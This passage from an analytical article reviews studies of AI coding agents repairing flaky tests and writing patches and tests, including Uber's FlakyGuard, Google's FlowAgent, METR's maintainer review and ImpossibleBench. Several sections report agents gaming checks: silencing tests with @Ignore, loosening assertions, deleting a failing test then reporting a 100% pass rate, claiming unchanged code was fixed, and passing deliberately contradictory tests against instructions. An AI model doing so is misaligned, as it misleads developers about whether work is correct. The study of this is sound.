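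Li and colleagues also tried two general repair tools, Agentless and AutoCodeRover, on this test. Both tools search for code largely by name, and both missed `ValidateIdentity`, the function that starts the background task. Its name does not suggest that it updates a database.

On the 295 tests, FlakyGuard repaired 194, while a version that gave the model only test code repaired 134. Li and colleagues counted any change that passed the reruns as a repair, with only spot checks by hand, so a relaxed mock could count as a success for either version. The paper's wider comparisons therefore don't show how often each method preserves what a test checks.

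### When a test may drop a condition

A test can require behavior that the software was never meant to guarantee. The right repair is then to remove that requirement, though the change may look much like the relaxed mock.

About a third of the accepted repairs (65 of 197) dealt with tests that assumed a fixed order. In one of the paper's examples, the production code loops over a map, Go's collection of keys and values, to build a string that it writes to storage. The test's mock accepted only one exact string. Go's specification doesn't fix the order of a map, as ianlancetaylor noted in *runtime* (2013), an entry in the language's issue tracker, so the same data can come out in a different order on the next run. FlakyGuard made the mock also accept an alternative string. This removed only the requirement for a particular order, and the test still rejects missing or wrong entries.

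Even here, the language's specification isn't enough to decide whether the repair is correct. If another program depends on the stored entries being sorted, the original test correctly failed, and the product should sort them before writing. A repair may drop a condition only if the product's specification doesn't require it.

By this rule, the relaxed mock is wrong if adding a program must also update the stored information. The original test suggests that it must, and Uber's developers told Li and colleagues they didn't want such fixes.

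Another accepted repair lengthened a timer from 1 millisecond to 200. In each round of a loop, the product code requests some data, then waits for either a stop signal, which ends the loop, or the timer, which starts another round. If both are ready, Go picks one at random ("uniform pseudo-random" in its *spec*). The test's mock allowed only one request, so the test failed whenever the timer started a second round. With the longer period, the stop signal arrives well before the timer fires.

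This change is legitimate because the test passes in the period, so customers never experience it, and the mock still rejects a second request. The failure could still return if a machine stalls for more than 200 milliseconds at the wrong moment.

Some relaxed assertions are harder to judge. FlakyGuard repaired some tests with mismatched timestamps by leaving those fields out of the comparison. That is reasonable if the exact time doesn't matter, but the test will also accept a record in which the product never set the time. Checking that the timestamp falls between the start and end of the test would avoid the flakiness and still catch a timestamp that was never set.

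In another example, a test requests data starting from the oldest date the product allows. The test calculates that date when the test program loads, and the product calculates it again when the request arrives. If the clock has reached the next second by then, the product rejects the request as too old. FlakyGuard moved the requested start one second later. The test no longer checks the exact boundary, so it would miss a bug that made the product reject the first permitted second. The test could also fail again if other tests ran for more than two seconds before it.

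### Why developers refused repairs

Uber's developers did not accept 183 of the 380 repairs. Li and colleagues describe the reasons without counting them:

- The repair didn't use the team's own helper functions for tests. Sometimes the model had read such a function and copied its contents into the test instead of calling it.
- The repair was an easy one, such as relaxing the mock, where developers wanted a more thorough one.
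- The repair was too long or too complex to read comfortably.
- A developer had fixed the test in the meantime and preferred that version.
- A handful of repairs changed what the test checked, for example by removing assertions.

Developers can reject a correct repair over helper functions, readability or timing, so the 48.2% they turned down is not an error rate. An accepted repair can also be wrong, because a reviewer can overlook a lost condition. To measure correctness, someone would have to judge every repair against the specification, accepted or not, and the paper doesn't report such a review.

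All the developers who answered an anonymous survey found the explanations that came with the repairs useful, but a convincing explanation can still be wrong. Li and colleagues examined 12 tests that Claude failed to repair even though it had the same context as o1. In four of them, Claude had diagnosed the wrong cause, and its explanations sounded plausible until the reruns failed.

### Faults that a test edit cannot fix

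FlakyGuard is allowed to edit only tests, so when a bug in the product makes a test flaky, FlakyGuard cannot make the right repair. It can only leave the test flaky or stop it from failing.

The main example may contain such a fault. The background task receives `ctx`, Go's context object, which can signal an operation to stop. In a live service, the context often belongs to the customer's request, and Go's standard web server cancels it once the request has finished. If `UpdateInfo` is still running then, the update could fail, and the code shown ignores any error it returns. The paper leaves out the code that would show whether this can happen at Uber. The test uses a context that is never cancelled, so making the test wait would not reveal the fault.

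One of the other repairs carries a similar risk. A test generated random inputs, some of which broke assumptions in the product code. FlakyGuard restricted the test to inputs that satisfy those assumptions. This is correct if the product can never receive the excluded inputs, but if a customer can send them, the test had found a real bug that it no longer covers.

### Silenced tests elsewhere

Google's FlowAgent skips tests already known to be flaky but has the same difficulty with ordinary ones. *Catching Developers in the Flow* (Ziftci, Greene and colleagues, 2026) explains that it steps in when a developer's change makes a test fail in CI, before the change enters the shared code. It can edit both product code and tests, and it shows a fix only if the tests then pass.

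In a trial on 195 failures, three experienced developers judged 131 fixes (67%) correct and the other 64 wrong or not quite right. After Google launched FlowAgent in October 2025, developers previewed its fixes on 65,069 changes and applied them on 28,554. As at Uber, the fixes they didn't apply were not all wrong. Some arrived too late, and some developers read a correct fix and typed it in themselves.

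Ziftci and colleagues give three examples of passing fixes that developers didn't apply. One marked the failing test with `@Ignore`, so it no longer ran. Another put the assertion inside a block that catches the error and ignores it. The third changed a test that counted the messages a billing program sent. The expected count should have changed from 2 to 3, but FlowAgent wrote "greater than 2".

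The paper treats this last fix as close but not exact. The test would also pass if the program sent six messages instead of three, which can be a serious error in a billing program. The relaxed mock at Uber had the opposite flaw, because it accepted too few calls.

Google's developers also rejected changes that would have been right elsewhere. One explained, "I didn't want to sort the list." Sorting is a standard fix when order doesn't matter, but only someone who knows the product can tell whether order matters. Ziftci and colleagues are adding a step to detect fixes that remove tests or undo the developer's change.

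*Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (Lee, 2026) describes a system with more freedom. It chose which features of a business web application to test, wrote the tests and repaired those that failed. In one repair, it replaced the assertion `toBe(5)` with `toBeTruthy()`, which accepts almost any value that isn't zero or empty, such as 4 or 500. In another group of tests, it deleted a test that had failed repeatedly, then reported a 100% pass rate for the remaining tests.

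Lee sorted 300 reports from a 126-day period into ten groups of test scenarios. Seven groups (70%) ended with all their remaining tests passing, and five (50%) did so without a weakened assertion or a deleted test. The abstract gives an average of 4.4 repair rounds for the groups that passed, but the paper's table and conclusion give 3.4, which matches the individual counts.

This is a case study of one prototype, and Lee classified the results without a second reviewer. Ten groups are too few for the percentages to apply elsewhere. But the two edits show that the system's own pass rate can rise when its tests get worse. Lee recommends that a person approve any change to an assertion and any reduction in the number of tests.

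### Three developers' accounts from 2026

Three developers who have written about using Claude on flaky tests say newer models can do more than those in the Uber study. Each describes one project and doesn't say how many repairs were right or wrong.

In *Lessons Learned from Fixing Flaky Tests with Claude*, Warne describes a suite of 1,360 tests that became flaky after a rewrite to run many of them in parallel. Claude proposed fixes, and he committed them without really understanding them. The failures became noticeably rarer but didn't stop. He then asked a colleague who knew the tests to review the commits, many of which the colleague questioned. Several sounded plausible but had no effect.

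Warne started over and asked Claude about every part of a fix that he didn't understand. Claude was often right, but occasionally it withdrew its explanation when he pressed it. After this second attempt, fewer than one run in ten had a flaky failure. He had not been able to tell from a drop in the overall failure rate which fixes were responsible.

*AI's "overnight" solution for our flaky tests took two weeks to adopt*, by Meissner at the software consultancy thoughtbot, describes a group of flaky tests that made 60% of CI runs fail. Several developers had tried and failed to fix them over the years. Claude Opus 4.6 ran the group hundreds of times overnight, changing the tests between batches, until no failures remained. It began with batches of five because the first errors appeared in about 20% of runs. Meissner later moved to batches of up to 100 to find rarer errors.

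Meissner then spent two weeks working out which changes had helped. Each test typically had one crucial addition, often on the wrong line, mixed in with fixed pauses and other edits that made no difference. To confirm that an edit was unnecessary, he sometimes had Claude run the test hundreds more times. He removed the unnecessary edits because he expected people and AI agents to copy them into other tests. The tests then returned to CI and had no failures on the main branch.

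Both developers got harmless but useless code from Claude, which passes for the same reason a useless edit passes FlakyGuard's reruns. Neither reports that Claude weakened an assertion.

In *Putting Claude up against our test suite*, Ayende gave Claude a week's worth of test failures from RavenDB, a database with over 32,000 tests. Claude opened a pull request with what he considered real fixes, though he had expected it to skip the tests or remove their assertions. Some of these fixes were in the product's code, which FlakyGuard could not have changed. Other fixes were superficial or didn't address the cause.

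One of the fixes Ayende praised was for a test that waited on the wrong resource. The value it checked was usually ready by the time the wait ended, and he puts the failure rate at 0.0002%. If that figure is accurate, it would take about 1.5 million clean runs to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate had fallen. A reviewer can check the repair much faster by reading the code to see which event sets the value and whether the test now waits for it.

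## Maintainers' review of 296 AI-written pull requests

Uber's developers rejected some correct repairs, so their rejection rate didn't measure how often the repairs were wrong. The same caution applies to AI-written fixes rejected by the maintainers of an open-source project, who decide what enters the shared code. A patch is unmergeable if they would not accept it as it stands. It may be incorrect, but it may instead be hard to read, lack tests or duplicate someone else's work.

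In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a study of whether maintainers would merge AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that counts a patch as correct if it passes the developers' tests. Four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests. Two of them work on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one on the documentation generator Sphinx, and one on the testing tool pytest. After METR adjusted for inconsistent reviewing, the share of patches the maintainers would merge was on average 24 percentage points below the share that passed the tests. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing patches.

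### How the maintainers reviewed

The patches came from five models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5) and covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. METR uploaded them to private copies of the projects and didn't tell the maintainers who or what had written each one. The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub much as they would any other pull request, but without CI results, though they knew the patches had passed some tests. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, which made the review more lenient than usual.

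Of the 296 patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR used the other 31 to check whether the tests were rejecting mergeable patches, and found that the maintainers would have merged a failing patch for only one of 27 tasks. The main analysis therefore treats every failing patch as unmergeable. This assumption may overstate the gap, because the 31 patches were not a random sample and OpenAI had found serious flaws in 16.4% of the benchmark's tasks in an audit. It does not affect the share of passing patches that maintainers refused.

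### Adjusting for inconsistent reviewers

METR also gave the maintainers 47 reference patches that people had written and the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, but on average rated them 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many of the rejections were probably over minor problems.

If these reviewers accept only 68% of patches that had already been merged, an AI system whose patches were just as good would also score about 68%. METR therefore divides each model's merge rate by 0.68. A model with a 34% merge rate gets an adjusted score of 50%.

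The average gap was 34.9 percentage points before the adjustment and 24.2 after it. These two figures are enough to recover the averages behind them. If *a* is the share of patches that pass the tests and *m* the share that maintainers would merge, then *a* − *m* = 34.9 and *a* − *m*/0.68 = 24.2, which gives:

| | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the tests | 57.6% | 57.6% |
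| Maintainers would merge | 22.7% | 33.4% |
| Gap | 34.9 points | 24.2 points |
| Share of passing patches refused | 61% | 42% |

METR's "roughly half" loosely describes the 42% figure. LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026) puts the refusal rate at between half and two-thirds, depending on the model, which is consistent with the unadjusted rates.

Dividing by 0.68 is exactly right only if the maintainers wrongly refuse 32% of mergeable patches and never accept an unmergeable one. If they sometimes accept unmergeable ones, the adjusted merge rate is too high. The baseline is also uncertain because it is based on 47 patches. A 95% interval for it runs from about 55% to 81%, which would put the share of passing patches refused between 28% and 51%. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty.

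### Wrong or only unwelcome

For each refusal, the maintainers chose one main reason:

| Main reason | Meaning | Is the patch incorrect? |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality | It doesn't resolve the issue, or it has bugs | Yes |
| Breaks other code | It damages something outside the issue | Yes |
| Code quality | It is verbose or ignores the project's standards | Not necessarily |
| Other | The maintainer recorded no specific reason | Unknown |

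METR charts the shares for each model, but its text gives no exact count of incorrect patches. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR as attributing "a meaningful chunk" of refusals to failures of core functionality. These patches had passed the tests without fixing the problem.

Simon Ritter of the Java company Azul told LeadDev that maintainers rarely rejected a patch for breaking other code, and took this as a sign that passing patches work for the project. But breakage in other code is hard to spot by reading a patch, and these maintainers had no test results. Only a test from another file exposed the faulty Django session patch.

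The mix of maintainers' objections varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more of its passing patches functionally wrong. With Claude Opus 4, many patches that would previously have failed the tests passed and drew complaints only about quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

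Wang and colleagues' estimates suggest that many of the refused patches did what the issue asked and were refused over quality alone. They estimated that 11% of patches were incorrect, or 31% with the undecided cases included, well below the 61% that METR's maintainers refused before the adjustment. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different AI tools and projects.

### Twenty-six minutes of repair

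METR had run a smaller study of a similar question in August 2025. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from stdlib, a large JavaScript library, and Hypothesis, a Python testing tool. The projects' developers had needed 1.3 hours per task on average. The agent passed the developers' tests in 38% of runs. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the agent's pull requests by hand and found that none could be merged without changes.

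Four of the 15 had passed the tests. One of these still got the core functionality wrong, and the other three were only unfinished. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three broke formatting or typing rules, and two had other quality problems.

METR's staff compared the patches with the human versions to estimate how long a developer would need to make them mergeable. A passing patch would take at least 15 minutes and 26 on average, about a third of the time a person had taken to do the task from scratch. The average for all 15 patches was 42 minutes. METR calls these estimates very rough.

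One task was to write a function that cuts text without splitting emoji and other characters that a computer stores in several parts. The agent's version counts the characters and then handles the case where there are none:

```js
count = breaks.length + 1;      // always at least 1
if ( count === 0 ) {
	return '';                  // can never run
}
```

The check is useless because the line above it adds one to the count. The code further down handles an empty text correctly anyway, so no test of the function's output can fail because of this mistake. A maintainer would still want the check removed, since the next reader may assume it does something.

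The earlier result of zero out of 15 is not directly comparable with the later study's results. Both projects in the earlier study demand thorough tests and documentation, while the maintainers in the 2026 study ignored missing tests. The earlier tasks were also much larger, with human-written patches that changed over 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the later study.

### Limits and replies

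METR's agents submitted each patch once and couldn't respond to comments, whereas a human contributor usually revises a pull request after review. METR thinks better prompts could resolve many of the quality complaints, and it doesn't claim that the models couldn't write mergeable patches. The models date from mid-2024 to late 2025, and newer ones may do better.

The study also covers only three of the benchmark's 12 projects. The adjusted gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. One maintainer reviewed all the pytest patches, so the larger gap there could reflect either the project's standards or that reviewer's.

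METR found that merge rates rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but considers this weak evidence. When it included only models that led the field when they were released, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

*Are LLMs not getting better?*, a reply on the blog Entropic Thoughts, predicts each model's merge rate from those of the others and finds that a flat line has a lower error (0.0100) than METR's gentle upward slope (0.0129). It concludes that the models had not improved at programming for over a year. Five noisy points can't support that conclusion, because a slope fitted to four of them can easily predict the fifth worse than a flat line does, even if merge rates are rising.

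Joel Becker, who co-wrote the study, drew nearly the opposite lesson. According to The Decoder, he argued that AI capabilities double every three to six months, so even a tenfold gap soon closes. METR estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% chance of passing the tests on tasks that take a person 50 minutes, but its patches had the same chance of being merged only on 8-minute tasks. Closing that gap would take fewer than three doublings, or 8 to 16 months at Becker's rate. His argument assumes that mergeability improves as fast as other capabilities, and METR's data can't show whether it does. The 50- and 8-minute estimates are also unstable, because the benchmark's tasks cover a narrow range of lengths and METR had to extrapolate.

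In FrontierCode, a later benchmark, maintainers set the standard in advance instead of reviewing every patch. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks from their own projects, spent over 40 hours on each task, and defined what would make a patch mergeable. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* reports that patches are graded using hidden tests and a list of criteria covering behaviour, damage to existing features, style and project conventions. Cognition sells its own coding agent, and Epoch AI currently labels the benchmark "Not enough info".

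### Rejected fixes on GitHub

Maintainers don't decide on real pull requests under the artificial conditions of METR's study, but the reasons for their decisions are harder to establish. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh, 2026) uses AIDev, a collection of pull requests by AI agents on GitHub. AIDev contains 3,225 fixes by Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude in projects with more than 100 stars. The projects had closed 1,497 (46.4%) without merging them.

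The researchers read the discussion and CI results for a random sample of 306 of these rejected fixes. Their 14 detailed reasons can be regrouped as follows:

| Reason for closing | Fixes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No clear reason | 151 | 49.3% |
| Inactivity | 53 | 17.3% |
| Replaced by another solution, low priority or otherwise not needed | 33 | 10.8% |
| The agent crashed, produced nothing or hit a usage limit | 26 | 8.5% |
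| Incorrect, incomplete, based on a misunderstanding, or damaging | 22 | 7.2% |
| CI failed | 21 | 6.9% |

Only 22 of the 306 discussions show that the project closed the fix because it was wrong. The number of wrong fixes is probably higher, since half of the sample has no recorded reason and nobody may have examined the inactive pull requests. Labelling also took some judgement, and the first two readers disagreed on 93 of the 306.

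CI had failed for at least 21 of the fixes. The paper doesn't report CI results for the other 285, so the number that passed CI and were then rejected is unknown. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) attributes a larger share of closures to CI. Of 326 unmerged fixes, 59 had failed tests and 7 had failed to build, 20% in total. Another 50 were incorrect or incomplete.

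Maintainers take CI results into account. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) found that each additional failed check was associated with about 15% lower odds of a merge. But reviewers tend to trust AI-written patches less than human ones even when they pass CI. In a survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), reviewers rated how willing they would be to accept, without asking for an explanation, changes that had passed CI. For changes meant to tidy code without altering its behaviour, 146 respondents rated the AI's version lower than a person's and 21 rated it higher. Some maintainers refuse AI-written code on principle or because it "looks AI to me", according to *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026). Such refusals don't show whether the code works. METR reduced this problem by hiding the author, though maintainers could still have guessed from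 the style.

### Inspecting 212 patches line by line

Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined correctness directly in *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, using 212 small changes, 187 of them bug fixes, from eight C projects, including the video software FFmpeg and the encryption library wolfSSL. They gave three models (GPT-4o, Ministral3-14B and Qwen3-Coder-30B) the affected file, the function's name and the developers' description of the change. Each model had one attempt.

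The researchers ran the projects' test suites wherever they could. Two PhD students then independently compared every patch with the developers' fix and traced by hand how it would handle inputs that triggered the bug. The students agreed on every patch. They accepted patches that differed from the developers' fix, including 49 of the 69 GPT-4o patches they judged correct.

| | GPT-4o | Ministral3-14B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
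|---|---|---|---|
| Patches run through a test suite | 143 | 117 | 98 |
| Passed | 124 | 84 | 77 |
| Judged correct, with or without a test run | 69 | 34 | 48 |
| Share of passing patches that were wrong | at least 56% | at least 64% | at least 44% |

The last row is a minimum calculated project by project, because the paper doesn't match individual test results with the inspectors' verdicts. For FFmpeg, the researchers could test 56 of GPT-4o's 75 patches, and all 56 passed. The inspectors judged only 10 of the 75 correct, so at least 46 of the patches that passed must have been wrong.

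One wrong patch was meant to fix a memory leak in libhl, a data structure library. The function had to release its hold on a piece of memory in two places, but GPT-4o added the release in only one. A reader can see the omission by checking each exit from the function, but a test would have to run the path that lacks the release and then measure memory use.

These are older or fairly small models that couldn't run tests or revise their work, so their failure rates are a poor guide to current agents. The weakness in the test suites doesn't depend on the model. As Chong and colleagues explain, the developers often hadn't added a test for the bug they were fixing. The suites then had pass-to-pass tests but no fail-to-pass test, so code that still had the bug could pass. In 15 cases GPT-4o returned the code unchanged, and at least one of those responses included a confident claim that the problem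 was fixed. One fail-to-pass test per bug would have rejected all 15.

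## Pull requests in which the agent also writes the tests

A fail-to-pass test catches a wrong fix only if the test's expected result is correct. Agents often write the fix and the test together, so an agent that misreads the task can write a wrong fix and a wrong test that the fix passes.

### A test copied from the code

The following case is invented. Customers of an online shop can enter a code for 10% off and a voucher for $5. According to a bug report, the program ignores the voucher when a customer uses both, and the 10% should come off whatever is left after the voucher. An AI agent overlooks the second part and takes the 10% off the full price:

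```python
def total(price, percent, voucher):
    return price * (100 - percent) / 100 - voucher    # the fix

def test_code_and_voucher():
    # 31.0 is what total() returned when the agent ran it
    assert total(40, percent=10, voucher=5) == 31.0
```

The correct total for a $40 order is (40 − 5) × 0.9 = $31.50, so the shop loses 50 cents on every such order. The old code returned 36, so the test is a fail-to-pass test, and it executes the only changed line. Mutation testing wouldn't expose the error either. If a tool changes the minus sign before `voucher` to a plus, the total becomes 41 and the test fails, which mutation testing counts as a success.

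Copying the code's output into the assertion adds a second weakness. If the agent had typed the plus sign by mistake, it would have copied 41 into the assertion and the test would still pass. An agent that works out the expected value from the bug report would catch that mistake, but it would still arrive at 31 if it had misread the report. Writing the test before the code prevents the agent from copying the output, but the agent can still misread the report.

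When somebody later corrects the calculation, the total changes to 31.50 and the test fails, which is a false rejection. A developer or agent who trusts the test may then undo the correction.

A test can expose the error only if its expected value comes from somewhere other than the agent's reading of the task. If the person reporting the bug had added that a $40 order should cost $31.50, an assertion with that number would fail on the agent's patch.

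Programmers sometimes copy a program's output into a test before they tidy the code, to check that its behaviour stays the same. This works because they want to keep the old behaviour. A test for a bug fix, however, has to check whether the new behaviour is correct.

The large studies of tests written by agents count tests, executed lines and assertions. They don't compare the tests' expected values with the specification, so they can't show how often the code and its tests contain the same error.

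### How much of the change the tests execute

Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, studied 4,882 pull requests by five coding agents, 532 in Java and 4,350 in Python. Of the 4,387 that changed product code, 49.6% also changed tests.

To measure coverage, the researchers ran each project's whole test suite on the agent's version. If the agent had changed any tests, they removed those changes and ran the suite again. They did this only for merged pull requests in projects they could build.

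| | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Merged pull requests measured | 213 | 1,664 |
| Changed lines that existing tests executed | 61.5% | 27.0% |
| Pull requests in which the agent also changed tests | 64 | 605 |
| Of these, the agent's tests raised coverage | 23 (35.9%) | 136 (22.5%) |
| Average coverage without the agent's tests | 70.5% | 24.8% |
| Average coverage with them | 86.1% | 34.5% |

In 64.8% of the Python pull requests, existing tests executed none of the changed lines, so a pass on those tests gives no direct evidence about the change.

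Much of the Python gap comes from files that no test loads. Python normally runs a file's import lines as soon as a test loads the file, yet 58.4% of the import lines that agents added never ran. The projects may have had no tests for those files, or the relevant tests may not have run properly in the researchers' environment. In the second case, the real coverage is higher than 27%.

The 35.9% for Java understates how useful the agents' tests were. In 27 of the 64 pull requests (42.2%), existing tests already executed every changed line, so coverage could not rise. The agents' tests raised coverage in 23 of the other 37, or 62%. In Python, existing tests already executed every changed line in only about 8% of pull requests. Of the Python pull requests without a coverage gain, 74.8% did add new tests, but those tests ran code other than the lines the agent had changed.

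Among bug fixes, the agents' tests raised coverage in 8 of 29 Java pull requests and 25 of 141 Python ones. But coverage is a poor measure of a fix's test, because existing tests may already run the faulty line with inputs that don't trigger the bug. A new test that does trigger it is valuable even if coverage stays the same.

A test can also execute a line without checking its result. The voucher fix changes one line, and that line's coverage is 100% whether the test uses the agent's assertion, asserts the correct value of 31.5, or asserts nothing.

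Tests most often missed the code that handles errors. In Python, 81.0% of the lines that agents added to error-handling blocks never ran, even with the agents' own tests included. The figure for Java was 86.0%, but of only 43 lines. A retry after a timeout, like the one that charged a customer twice, belongs in such a block.

Dipongkor and colleagues didn't compare agents' pull requests with people's, so their results don't show that agents test less than people do. *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* (Haque, Ingale and Csallner, 2026) found that, in projects with more than 100 stars, the share of agents' pull requests that added or modified a test file rose from 31% in January 2025 to 52% in July. The figure for Codex, which submitted 69% of July's pull requests, rose from 31% in May to 58% in July, while the figure for Devin, another agent, stayed at about a third.

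### Mocks and signs of flakiness

Mocks can also contain the agent's misunderstanding. Whoever writes a mock decides how it imitates the real component, so an agent that believes a timed-out payment never went through will write a mock that behaves that way. The test then checks the code against the agent's belief about the gateway, so it can pass even if that belief is wrong.

Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, examined over 1.2 million commits from 2025 in 2,168 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects that had set-up files for coding agents. Among commits that changed tests, 36% of agents' commits added a mock, compared with 26% of other commits. The abstract applies these percentages to all commits, but that can't be right, since only 23% of agents' commits changed tests.

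Hora and Robbes counted a commit as adding a mock if it introduced a new name containing a word such as "mock", "stub" or "fake". In a manual check of 100 such commits, 94 were correctly identified. The count therefore includes both useful and harmful stand-ins. For example, the `LateReplyGateway` that exposed the double-charge fault would have counted if its author had called it `FakeGateway`. A mock does harm when it leaves out the behaviour that matters, or when it stops requiring a call that the product must make, as in the relaxed test at Uber.

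The evidence on flakiness is weaker. For *Beyond Test Presence*, researchers scanned Python test files for code that often makes tests unstable, such as random values, file access and use of the current time. The paper reports a "candidate rate" of 0.435 for agents' tests and 0.301 for people's. (The 0.41 in its abstract comes from a random subset of the agents' files.) The paper also describes a second stage that would run 1,000 of the flagged tests from each group 100 times each, but it gives no results from that stage, so the share of candidates that are actually flaky is unknown.

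Even the candidate rate is hard to interpret, because the paper defines it both as the number of suspicious patterns in a file and as the percentage of tests with at least one. The first definition seems to fit the numbers better. The paper's separate rates for four kinds of pattern add up to only 11.3% for the agents, so those patterns could hardly appear in 43.5% of the agents' tests. If the rate is a count per file, a file with many tests will score higher than a file with few, even if the tests are equally stable.

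### Comparing pull requests within the same project

A much larger comparison is more favourable to agents. Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026), in *Testing with Coding Agents*, analysed 114,134 pull requests that 391 Java projects merged between January 2025 and April 2026. An agent had taken part in 18,375 of them, and the other 95,759 showed no trace of one. The researchers compared the two groups within each project and adjusted for the size of the change. Their estimates for a typical project are:

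| | No trace of an agent | Agent took part | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes any test code | 45.8% | 55.0% | 1.65 |
| Adds a test of the changed code | 34.5% | 43.3% | 1.56 |
| Modifies a test of the changed code | 26.4% | 21.7% | 0.76 |
| Deletes a test of the changed code | 4.6% | 3.7% | 0.77 |

The last three rows cover only pull requests that change both product code and tests. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. An odds ratio above 1 means that the event was more common in the agent group.

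The agents' new tests also more often had an oracle (an assertion, a check on a mock or an expected error). Of these tests, 6.4% had none, compared with 10.6% in the other group. Part of this gap may come from the method, because the researchers looked for oracles only in the test itself, and people somewhat more often put their checks in shared helper functions. An oracle can also be wrong, as in the voucher test.

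In most other respects, Milanese and colleagues detected no difference between the two groups' new tests. This includes how often a test creates a mock, although that estimate is imprecise and leaves out mocks that several tests share. In the 95 projects whose tests they could run, they also found no significant difference in the coverage of new product code. *Beyond Test Presence* even reports an advantage for agents on awkward inputs, with zero appearing as an input in 27.7% of the agents' cases and 11.2% of the people's.

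People often skip tests too. Milanese and colleagues cite a study by Levin and Yehudai of 61 Java projects, from before coding agents existed. In half of those projects, fewer than a quarter of the bug-fixing commits changed or added any tests.

It is less clear whether the agents' lower rate of editing and deleting tests is good, since they may be leaving sound tests alone or leaving obsolete ones in place. Milanese and colleagues cite a benchmark by Shang and colleagues that suggests the latter. Three coding agents could repair failing tests, but they did worst on tests that still passed and no longer checked the updated behaviour. The agents were working from failure messages, which passing tests don't produce.

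### Why the results differ

When Milanese and colleagues pooled all their pull requests, nearly the same share changed test code in the agent group (60.1%) as in the other group (59.4%). But the agents worked more in projects with less testing, so the way researchers combine projects can change the result.

Agents can include tests more often than people in every project and still have a lower rate when the projects are pooled. In an invented example, people include tests in 80% of their pull requests to one project, and agents in 85%. In a second project, the rates are 30% for people and 40% for agents. If people submit 900 pull requests to the first project and 100 to the second, while agents submit 100 to the first and 900 to the second, the pooled rates are 75% for people and 44.5% for agents.

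*Human-Agent versus Human Pull Requests* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by largely the same group, pooled data across its projects. It covered four programming languages and found tests in 42.9% of agents' pull requests and 40.0% of people's. The other comparisons of agents with people, on mocks and on flakiness, also report pooled rates, so some of the gaps they found may reflect the projects agents work in.

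The studies also cover different languages. The large comparison is limited to Java, the flakiness study is limited to Python, and the mock study includes no Java projects. Dipongkor and colleagues used the same method for Java and Python and found that existing tests executed more than twice as large a share of the changes in Java. Agents could well write sound tests in Java projects and weaker ones elsewhere.

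Agents' tendency to write new tests may also explain some of the difference in mocks. Writing a new test is more likely to introduce a mock than editing an old one, so a count by commit would show more mocks for agents even if each of their tests used no more mocks than a test written by a person.

Finally, several of these results describe only merged pull requests. In Dipongkor and colleagues' data, projects had merged 62% of the agents' pull requests that included tests and 77% of those that didn't, so tests appear in 44% of the merged pull requests and 62% of the rest. Studying only merged work can make agents seem to write tests less often than they do. Haque and colleagues found that tests tend to come with larger changes, which may be one reason for the lower merge rate.

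The merged sample probably overstates the quality of agents' tests, though, because projects refuse many of the agents' fixes and reviewers may improve a weak test before they accept it. Milanese and colleagues couldn't separate what the agent first submitted from what changed during review. A team reviewing a new pull request sees the agent's first version, so it shouldn't assume that the tests will be as good as those in the merged sample. But some of the reviews can't have been thorough, since projects merged the median agent-supported pull request after 0.6 hours, compared with 9.7 hours for the other group.

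### When an agent can edit the tests

Milanese and colleagues looked for edits that weaken an existing test in the crudest way, by removing its oracle altogether. They found such edits in 0.79% of the tests that agent-supported pull requests modified and 0.49% of those modified in the other group. The cases were concentrated in a few projects, and some edits may have harmlessly moved an assertion into a helper function, so the researchers draw no conclusion about which group weakens tests more.

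The count also misses changes to expected values. If an agent replaces 31.5 with 31.0 in an assertion, the data contain one removed assertion and one added assertion, whether or not the new value is correct.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often agents choose passing the tests over doing the task. It uses tasks from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a collection of short programming problems, with the tests altered to contradict the task descriptions. One version changes a single expected value, as if the voucher report specified $31.50 and the test expected $32. The other keeps the original assertion and adds a second one that contradicts it.

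Zhong and colleagues told the agents to follow the task description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. An agent that passed had therefore violated these instructions, so they call the share of passes the cheating rate.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered value and 54% of those with contradictory assertions. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% of the tasks with contradictory assertions, and OpenAI's o3 passed 49%. Cheating was much rarer on the short problems, where GPT-5 passed 2.9% of those with one altered value.

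These rates come from tasks that nobody could complete properly, so they don't show how often agents cheat in ordinary work. Real projects contain tests that conflict with the task, but many of those are out of date and need the kind of edit the experiment forbade.

Zhong and colleagues then tried several ways to reduce cheating on the SWE-bench tasks:

| Measure | Effect on cheating | Effect on ordinary tasks |
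|---|---|---|
| Hide the tests | Falls to nearly zero | Agents solve fewer |
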